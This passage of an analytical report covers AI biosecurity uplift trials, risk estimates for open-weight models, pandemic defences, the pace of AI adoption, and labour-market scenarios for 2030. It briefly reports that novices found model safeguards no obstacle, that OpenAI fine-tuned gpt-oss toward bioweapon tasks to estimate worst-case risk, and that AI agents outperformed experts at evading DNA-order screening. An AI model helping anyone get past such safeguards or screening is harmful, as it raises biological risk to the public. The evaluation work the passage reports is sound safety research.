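The other laboratory evidence is thin. In 2025 an American national laboratory ran a pilot with ten employees who had never done such work. Five had access to an OpenAI model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. The AI group did slightly better, but with ten people the difference could easily be due to chance.

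A 2026 trial on computers found a much larger effect. Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this result with two earlier trials of planning that found no significant benefit over the internet, including one by OpenAI with 100 participants and GPT-4. Scale AI, which took part in the 2026 trial, reports that the novices with AI beat specialists on several of the tests. Nearly 90% of these novices said that the models' safeguards were no real obstacle.

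AI also helps experts, at least with planning. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists who drew up plans for a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though no plan was fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with experts in a laboratory, which is the most important gap in the evidence. At the present rate of trials, models are already out of date by the time each result appears. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new laboratory trial about every six months and gives a shortage of skilled staff, more than money, as the main obstacle.

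### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the company trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below the "High" level on its own risk scale. gpt-oss may have added slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

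Training for the worst case is the right kind of test for a model that nobody can recall once it is released, because anyone with the weights can do the same training. The result is now out of date. It showed that one model was no worse than o3, which was also one of the models that participants in Hong and colleagues' study used.

Newer open-weight models do much better than most biologists on written biology tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the American company's open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others on tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. All 13 beat the expert score on the human pathogens test. SecureBio had earlier given the same kinds of test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5.

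| Subject of the test | Experts | Best open-weight model, by November 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| Rare specialist knowledge | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

The questions and grading may have differed slightly between the two sets of results, so gaps of a few points mean little. The open-weight models score close to a closed model that was among the best in April. Kimi K3 came out in July, so the lag for this kind of knowledge seems to be no longer than the lag for hacking.

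Reflection AI nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. If every developer measures its model against the last one released, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single assessment shows.

Government testers have published more about hacking than about biological misuse. NIST's preliminary results for Kimi K3 cover only cyber capabilities, and CAISI's main capability findings for GLM-5.2 concern its general and hacking abilities. Neither set of results shows whether a 2026 open-weight model would help a person do biological work in a real laboratory.

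### How much the guess matters

A small chance of a very large loss can outweigh frequent smaller ones. The expected loss per year is the probability of the event in that year, p, multiplied by the harm it would do, H:

E = p × H

Suppose that free hacking models add $50 billion a year to global cybercrime losses, and that a pandemic started with the help of an open-weight model would cost $15 trillion, which is in the range of estimates for COVID-19. The remaining assumption is how much open-weight models raise the yearly probability of such a pandemic.

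| Added probability per year | Expected biological loss per year | Compared with $50 billion of cyber losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $150 billion | Three times as much |
| 1 in 300 | $50 billion | The same |
| 1 in 1,000 | $15 billion | Less than a third |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.5 billion | 3% |

Reasonable people could defend any of these rows, and the answer changes a hundredfold from the first to the last. Changing the harm affects the answer less. Also counting 15 million deaths at $1 million each doubles H, which makes the two risks equal at 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 300.

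Experience won't soon show how likely such a pandemic is. If the true probability is 1 in 100 a year, there is still a 90% chance that ten years pass without one. If it is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 99%. A decade without such a pandemic would therefore barely help to tell the two apart, whereas a single quiet year is already some evidence about the risk from hacking.

Trials can narrow the guess a little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what it would mean if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made success five times as likely. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the yearly probability of a human-caused pandemic without AI were 1 in 1,000, and doubled in the same way, AI would add another 1 in 1,000, and the third row would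 apply. But not every outbreak becomes a pandemic, and the forecast is itself a judgement. The same forecasters were also far off about the 2025 trial. As a group, they expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did.

The calculation is most useful for identifying the disagreement that matters, which is about the added probability. Two people who put it at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 will disagree about open-weight models even if they accept the same evidence about hacking.

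### Defences that work whoever has the model

Halving the harm from a pandemic reduces the expected loss as much as halving its probability. Measures that limit the harm also work against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so they can be worth paying for even if the risk from AI turns out to be tiny. Toner names several such measures, along with checks on who can buy key materials. She thinks it was already clear that models would be able to help novices create known pathogens, and that the time to prepare had therefore begun.

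**Screening of DNA orders.** Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from companies that can check the requested sequence and the customer before shipping. These checks can stop an order even if the customer used an AI model without safeguards. American rules still have gaps, as Gounder wrote in September 2026. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in February. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls the bill the most significant policy development of the period. Screening also has to keep improving, because AI agents have outperformed the median expert in computer tests of evading it, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

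Detecting outbreaks earlier through disease surveillance gives every other defence more time. Many countries began testing sewage during the COVID-19 pandemic, but most programmes test only for diseases on a set list. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal an unfamiliar disease, but it costs more, and as of 2025 only small programmes did it routinely.

**Protective equipment.** A good mask works even against an airborne disease that nobody has identified. In March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, roughly 0.3% of the 3.5 billion that officials thought a severe pandemic could require. By January 2022 it held about 750 million, and the government then offered 400 million of them to the public. Masks expire, so a stockpile needs steady funding even in years without a pandemic.

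**Faster vaccines.** In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, about a third of the time that the first COVID-19 vaccines took. No country has yet shown that it can do this, and in August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which were among the fastest to develop in 2020. AI may speed up vaccine design, but human trials and building factories take most of the time. Of these four defences, masks are the only one that a government could buy within a lag of a few months, provided that it orders them before other buyers do.

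## How fast does AI enter ordinary work?

Open-weight developers can match a frontier model within months, but the release of a better model doesn't by itself change how an insurance company handles claims. The economic version of the argument from speed depends on adoption, which looks faster by some measures than by others. Most American adults have used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but American workers used it for only about 6% of their working hours in 2025.

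*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known case for expecting slow adoption. They consider AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy but took decades to do so.

### The stages between a model and its effects

The essay separates invention, the development of new methods such as large language models, from innovation, the development of products that use them. Diffusion comes last, when people start using the products and organisations change how they work to suit them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion in two and lists what slows each stage.

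| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of whether the product helps people | The last steps to a usable product; unreliable models |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product; safety |
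| Adaptation | Highly personalised products and services | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A high test score is weak evidence that a product will be useful. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Products also have to be reliable, and Kapoor and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. Errors also build up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 20 steps without a mistake in only 36% of attempts.

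Developers often can't fix such problems until they see how a product fails in use, so slow adoption also slows innovation. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts the chess program AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars have been in development for about twenty years because each improvement needs trials on real roads.

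AI enters work most slowly in fields where mistakes can kill people. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After a failure like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next product for longer. Rare situations cause similar delays for self-driving cars, as Prospect magazine explains in its account of the essay.

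The comparison with factory electrification applies to the last stage, adaptation. Steam-powered factories had many floors, with the machines packed around one central engine. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped*, the first factory owners to switch to electric motors kept this layout and gained little. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the floor to suit the flow of production. The shift took about 40 years, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

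A company that uses AI to write the same reports for the same meetings is like those early factory owners. But offices will probably take less than 40 years to adapt, because an accounting firm can try a new way of working next month and drop it if it fails, while a factory owner had to put up a new building.

### What they predict and what they recommend

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will most likely take decades to enter ordinary work, but they give no probabilities. They also recommend that people keep control of AI systems and that governments prepare for harm instead of trying to stop AI from spreading. A reader can accept either the forecast or the advice without accepting the other.

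The essay and *Lab vs. Life* both discuss human supervision of AI. According to the essay, more and more human work will probably consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, partly because badly supervised AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. *Lab vs. Life* points out that supervision is also a choice, and that companies may be tempted to do without it. If they do, adoption could be faster than the essay's forecast.

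Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if models keep improving rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether their thesis is right. They found it strange that many readers came round to their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025.

This makes the thesis hard to test, and the authors concede that many readers find it almost tautological. They did make one dated prediction. When asked about 2027, they said the world would be much like it was in 2025. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson found that average economic growth and unemployment below 5% fitted their view so far. Those figures would fit a forecast of rapid change beginning in 2028 equally well.

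### The case for faster adoption

AI can arrive overnight in software that people already use, whereas electricity needed new wiring. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that we can't infer from access to a feature who uses it or what for. They cite ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after the first one was released, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

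Later usage figures weaken this example. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the figure at under 1% for free users and 7% for Plus subscribers. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose the type of model automatically, and within days the shares had risen to 7% and 24%, although those users hadn't learned anything or changed their habits. A developer can fix an awkward product for hundreds of millions of people at once, but it can't do the same for a hospital's rules on who may sign a prescription.

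Another objection is that employers would need to reorganise less around a capable enough system. Earlier technologies forced them to restructure jobs, but *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents a stronger version, in which AI also learns at work, as a new employee does. AI could also help install itself. An agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) could already write the program that connects it to a company's customer records.

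Kapoor and Narayanan are "extremely skeptical" that agents will be drop-in replacements for workers. They argue that the main bottlenecks lie outside the technology, so better technical design can't remove them. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century equipment, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Their argument is strong where the obstacle is a law or a regulator. It is weaker for the large amount of installation work that is merely tedious, such as cleaning up data and writing instructions, because AI can make that work cheaper.

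Companies that wait may also lose out to competitors. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, and some may ignore rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. The authors answer that liability, regulation and customers' fear of errors will hold back reckless companies too. They add that in fields such as law, rivals may use AI to produce more work against each other without much benefit to society. That may be true, but it concerns the benefits of adoption rather than its speed. Two law firms competing this way would both adopt AI quickly.

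*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, makes the most radical objection. The group, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to make the usual barriers irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a system would still face barriers outside its own design, but they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

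*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions more than about AI. But it calls Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The critique is mainly about AI's eventual effect on humanity, so it is a weak argument against expecting slow adoption over the next ten years.

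### Attackers face few of these limits

Misuse of AI can spread quickly even if offices adopt it slowly, because criminals can skip procurement and tolerate unreliable software. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten simulated attacks. That success rate would be enough for a criminal, but a payroll program that paid people correctly in only three months out of ten would be useless.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their forecast of slow adoption covers only the economy, and that their views on misuse rest on the balance between attack and defence. Thompson accepts their account of the economy but is much more worried about hacking and biological weapons.

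### Trying AI and relying on it

In May 2026, 62% of Americans reported using generative AI at work or in their personal lives, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Narrower questions produce much lower figures.

| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who use generative AI for any purpose | 62% | May 2026 |
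| American employees who ever use AI in their job | about 51% | Late 2025 |
| American employees who say their employer has introduced AI | 38% | Late 2025 |
| EU businesses with at least ten staff that use AI | 20% | 2025 |
| American employees who use AI in their job every day | 12% | Late 2025 |
| American businesses that used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | about 9% | Mid-2025 |
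| American working hours in which people use generative AI | 5.7% | August 2025 |

The employee figures come from the polling company Gallup, and *AI Adoption tells Two separate Stories* uses the same survey to argue that AI has had little effect on most occupations. The EU figure comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The figure for American businesses comes from the Census Bureau. That share later rose to roughly 17%, largely because the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services.

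The share of working hours is the best of these measures of how much people rely on AI. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in a survey that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A year later they put the share at 5.7%, which is a little over two hours in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. The share is small but has risen fast, and no more recent figure is available to show how it has changed with the much better agents of 2026.

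Even people who use AI regularly may use it only for minor tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that included using it to type up dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Researchers disagree about whether AI adoption is fast by historical standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* likewise finds that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive, while anyone can open a chatbot for free. *AI is Not Normal Technology* considers smartphones and search engines a fairer comparison, which spread in years rather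 than decades.

The paper also argued that curiosity drove ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in its first two months, since the next 100 million took about another year. Growth then picked up again, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Curiosity doesn't explain this later growth, although a weekly user may ask only one question that week.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that surveys of people also miss automated use. A bank's software might send a million documents to a model overnight without any employee using AI. Spending figures include this kind of use. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by July 2026, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected $90 billion by the end of that year. The two young companies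 have grown very fast, but their combined revenue is still less than 0.1% of the world's economic output.

### Pilots in firms, agents at home

Organisations often try AI without going on to use it routinely. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), based on interviews in organisations such as charities, found frequent experiments but few lasting deployments. The interviewees blamed a shortage of skilled staff, slow internal approval and memories of earlier technology that had failed. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* reports similar obstacles in business. Managers are unsure whether AI will pay for itself and tend to underestimate how much of the firm they will have to change.

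AI has entered programming faster than most other work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. Programmers can test whether code works, undo mistakes, and often choose their own tools. Nurses can't test or undo a change to a patient's treatment, or choose the tools they use for it.

Individuals also move quickly when they don't need anyone's approval. In autumn 2026 several companies launched personal agents, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's agent, Muse, in about six weeks. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for customers on its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers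 on 2 December.

These agents fit the objection that AI can arrive without reorganisation, because connecting an email account takes minutes. But people who set up an agent may only be trying it rather than relying on it, and neither company has shown how many still use theirs after a few months. Agents may also enter workplaces before employers have decided on a policy, if employees connect their work accounts themselves.

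### Long tasks and real work

The AI capabilities available to employers are growing much faster than employers' use of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's capabilities by its time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that researchers first record how long human experts take to complete various tasks, then estimate how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

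METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) shortened the estimate to about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. The best public models had time horizons of 27 hours, more than three working days, up from about one hour in March 2025.

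A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person that long, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace someone for three days. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the horizon is much shorter. The tasks are also mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check. METR tried some tasks that depend on judgement too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

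Epoch AI tested six models on its own work that month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect from employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

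The two results are compatible. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the answer, so models have improved most on tasks like METR's. Epoch's tasks came from one small research group, and other employers may have lower standards or simpler work. An average of 82% may also save an employee a lot of time if checking and finishing the work is faster than doing it from scratch. This average supports using AI as an assistant much more than as a replacement.

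Difficulty can also come from the workplace rather than the task. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that an agent can have technical capability without organisational capability. An agent that can easily write a purchase order may also need to know that the budget holder is on leave, that her deputy can approve only small sums, and that two departments disagree about the supplier. Much of this is never written down, so even a better model can't simply read it.

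AI companies should have the fewest such problems, since their staff know the models well and can change their own procedures. Yet in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help only an estimated 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. If agents keep improving at that rate, unreliability may stop being the main obstacle well before organisations have rearranged their work.

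### Chips and electricity

Computing capacity also limits how fast AI can spread. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but every answer from a model takes computing time on scarce chips. *AI Adoption tells Two separate Stories* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If each user's consumption triples in a year, as it might when people switch from chatbots to agents, that growth can support only about 10% more users, unless models come to need less computing for the same work.

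In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A million people working this way would need $600 billion of AI a year, six times OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in July. At present prices, such intensive use makes sense only for very valuable work. Typing up a doctor's notes takes far less computing power, so shortages of it will slow the spread of long-running agents more than that of simple assistants.

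Building more capacity takes time. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double their use in 2025. It said that late grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment limit growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grids can now supply. *AI in 2026* (Cahn, 2025) predicted that data centres would fall behind schedule in 2026 while more people took up AI. Both can happen at once because developers can serve new users with existing chips until those run short.

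### Differences between countries

AI use varies widely across Europe. In 2025, 42% of Danish businesses with at least ten employees used AI, compared with about 5% in Romania. Businesses in both countries could buy the same models on the same day, so access can't explain the gap. AI systems can't do much with paper records, and Danish businesses were already far more digital than Romanian ones.

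Microsoft estimated from its own usage data that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in late 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. In surveys, about twice as many Americans report using AI, so comparisons between countries are reliable only within one source. Microsoft's ranking still suggests that a country can build the leading models without having the highest rate of use.

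Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that the United States led China by only six to twelve months in models but by much more in what adoption requires, including cloud computing, digital records and trained workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that past technological revolutions benefited the countries that spread a technology widely more than those that invented it.

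The memory shortage may also affect poorer countries most. The market research company IDC says AI takes up about half of available memory capacity, and IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 29% more in 2026. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for under $200 in 2025, and IDC forecasts about 180 million in 2027. For many people such a phone is the only way to use AI, so demand for chips in rich countries could delay adoption in poor ones.

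## When would adoption become an economic shock, and has one begun?

Employers can adopt AI quickly without causing mass unemployment if the people who lose their jobs soon find others. Unemployment rises when people lose jobs faster than they find new ones, so the pace of adoption matters as well as the number of jobs AI eventually affects. American data up to mid-2026 show no general loss of jobs to AI, but they do show weak hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to it. Economists disagree about how much of this weakness is due to AI.

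### How job losses turn into unemployment

The standard account of unemployment uses two monthly rates. The rate of job loss, s, is the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month. The rate of job finding, f, is the share of unemployed people who find work. If u is the unemployment rate, then s × (1 − u) of the labour force enters unemployment each month and f × u leaves it. When the two flows are equal, unemployment settles at:

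u = s / (s + f)

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts s at about 0.92% and f at about 23% for the United States in normal times. The table shows what happens if s doubles, f falls to 18%, or both.

| | Job loss per month (s) | Job finding per month (f) | Unemployment (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 0.92% | 23% | 3.8% |
| Job losses double | 1.84% | 23% | 7.4% |
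| Job finding falls | 0.92% | 18% | 4.9% |
| Both | 1.84% | 18% | 9.3% |

In the last row, unemployment rises by 5.5 points, which exceeds the working threshold for a crisis (five points within two years). About 93% of the rise to its new level happens in the first year.

Suppose AI removes ten million of the roughly 160 million US jobs. In an ordinary month, about 1.5 million employed Americans become unemployed. If the AI losses took ten years, they would add 83,000 people to that monthly number, and unemployment would settle at about 4.1%. If they took two years, they would add 417,000, and unemployment would reach 4.9%, as long as people still found work at the usual rate.

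People who lost their jobs would probably take longer to find new ones, because many people from the same occupations would be looking at once, often for jobs they had never trained for. If the job-finding rate f fell to 15%, unemployment would reach 7.3%. In this example, slower job finding raises unemployment more than the job losses themselves do.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Korinek and colleagues built a model that turns assumptions about AI into paths for growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030. It treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse. AI helps her draft discharge instructions and may take over charting vital signs, but it can't bathe a patient. She may also gain new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

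The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, and are exposed to AI. The rest, from electricians to cleaners, do work that AI doesn't affect before 2030 in the model. This division is crude, since the model counts nurses as cognitive workers, yet Anthropic names nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into.

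A scenario consists mainly of five assumptions about AI:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI (a, in logarithms) | 0.30 (35%) | 0.45 (57%) | 0.80 (123%) |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
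| New human tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Three short formulas give most of the results, at least approximately:

Work done with AI = m × d

Work that people lose = m × d × ψ × (1 − ρ)

Gain in the economy's productivity ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

In the substantial scenario, AI takes part in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of all work. People lose 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 7%, of the work they did before. Productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%, where 0.6 is the labour share of national income before AI. People lose 27% of their former work in the extreme scenario and 1% in the modest one.

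When AI replaces workers, they can lose much more in wages than the economy gains in productivity. Suppose a lawyer charges $100 to review a contract and an AI system can do it for $95. The economy saves only $5, but $95 that used to be a wage now goes to the owners of software and data centres. Labour's share of income can therefore fall a long way even when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Part of that fall is reversed because the tasks that still need people become scarcer relative to everything else and take a larger share of spending.

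How workers and owners divide the gain depends on how easily companies can add chips, data centres and other capital. If capital were unlimited at today's rate of return, the whole gain in the substantial scenario would go to wages, which would rise by about 5.5%. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is harder to expand, so its owners earn a higher return and the average wage rises by only about 2%.

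Two further obstacles cause unemployment in the model. Employers cut cognitive workers' pay slowly, closing about half of the gap to the full-employment wage each year, so some workers lose their jobs instead of taking lower pay. These workers then have trouble entering other occupations. In normal times, an hour spent looking for work in the other group is only 17% as effective as an hour looking in one's own. This falls to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme scenario.

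### Three versions of 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
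| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to notice. The extreme scenario would be a crisis. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) reports that almost 14% of workers in that scenario lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones. The economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn about the same as they would have without it, because their share of income is 45% instead of 60%. Electricians' and builders' gains roughly offset office workers' losses.

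The substantial scenario is harder to classify. Unemployment rises by less than a point, far less than in an ordinary recession. But about 100 million Americans have cognitive jobs, so a fall of 3.9% would remove nearly four million in three and a half years, more than the two million that the working definition of a shock requires. It would count as a shock only if most of the people affected couldn't find comparable work. The model can't be used to test that, because anyone in it who changes group immediately earns the new group's average wage, whereas real workers who lose a job and change occupation often take large pay cuts.

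Unemployment in the extreme scenario depends heavily on how far pay can fall. Total unemployment would be 15.2% if cognitive wages hardly fell, but only 3.1% if they could fall freely, in which case they would be 42% lower than without AI. A low unemployment rate would therefore be weak evidence that office workers had escaped harm, since they might have kept their jobs by accepting much less money.

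### How far to trust the scenarios

Anthropic published the model through its Anthropic Institute. The company has an interest in how people see its products, but it isn't obvious which way that would bias the results, because dramatic figures make the technology look powerful to investors and mild ones might reassure governments. The equations and the source of each number are public, so others can change the assumptions and see how the results change. Independent economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft without being asked to endorse it.

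Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They took the starting point from data but chose the values for 2030. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of all work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or about 1.4% of all work. To reach the 2030 values, this share would have to double about every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 14 months in the substantial one and every nine or ten months in the extreme one.

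The paths hardly differ before the end of 2027. The model predicts good employment figures for 2026 even in the extreme scenario, so such figures can't rule that scenario out. In *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Brown (2026) reports that Korinek said the next year or two would show how fast capabilities and adoption were growing.

The model omits some things that would make the outcome worse. It doesn't include job losses caused by lower spending, such as when a restaurant dismisses a waiter because an accountant who lost her job has stopped eating out. It also leaves out financial crises and advanced robots, which could take the manual jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into. Other omissions might make the outcome better, such as government help for people changing occupation. Some economists who read the draft also questioned whether the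 exposed occupations would shrink at all. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper, for example, people may buy so much more of it that law firms need more staff.

### What the public and economists expect

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and ran their answers through the model. Of those surveyed, 52% thought AI would be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Another question found that 39% expected AI to make Nobel-level scientific discoveries by 2030, while 40% thought it never would. The median respondent expected someone displaced by AI to need about eight months to find work in a new occupation, compared with three months for a job search in normal times.

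For the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was unemployment of 4.6% in 2030, the same as in the substantial scenario. The results match partly because the survey didn't ask how many new tasks AI would create or how fast wages would adjust, so the researchers used the values from the substantial scenario. Answers also varied widely. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to save at least half the time.

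Most economists expect smaller effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year and other indicators to stay near their historical trends, even though on average they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that finishes programming tasks that take a person five days.

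The economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid version, in which AI runs companies as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks. That AI would be more capable than anything in Anthropic's extreme scenario, which has no such robots. Yet the median economist expected the rapid version to bring growth of only about 3.5% a year, compared with 15% in the extreme scenario. The economists cited shortages of energy and chips, slow adoption, and sectors where people would remain the bottleneck. The main disagreement is therefore about how fast capable models change an economy, and much less about how capable they will be.

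A threshold based only on unemployment would miss people who have given up looking for work, because they are not counted as unemployed. In the rapid version, the economists expected unemployment of 6%, but they also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. By the Institute's figures, a fall of that size means almost ten million fewer people in the labour force. Some of them would be retiring as the population ages, but others would have given up looking.

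The economists answered before the spring 2026 models came out, so they might now give the rapid version more than 14%. Even economists who have estimated small effects take larger ones seriously. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on output is slightly below the modest scenario, but in July 2026 he joined more than 200 economists, executives and researchers in asking governments to prioritise research on AI's economic effects and prepare for them. They said the transformation could be "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

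### Young workers in exposed jobs

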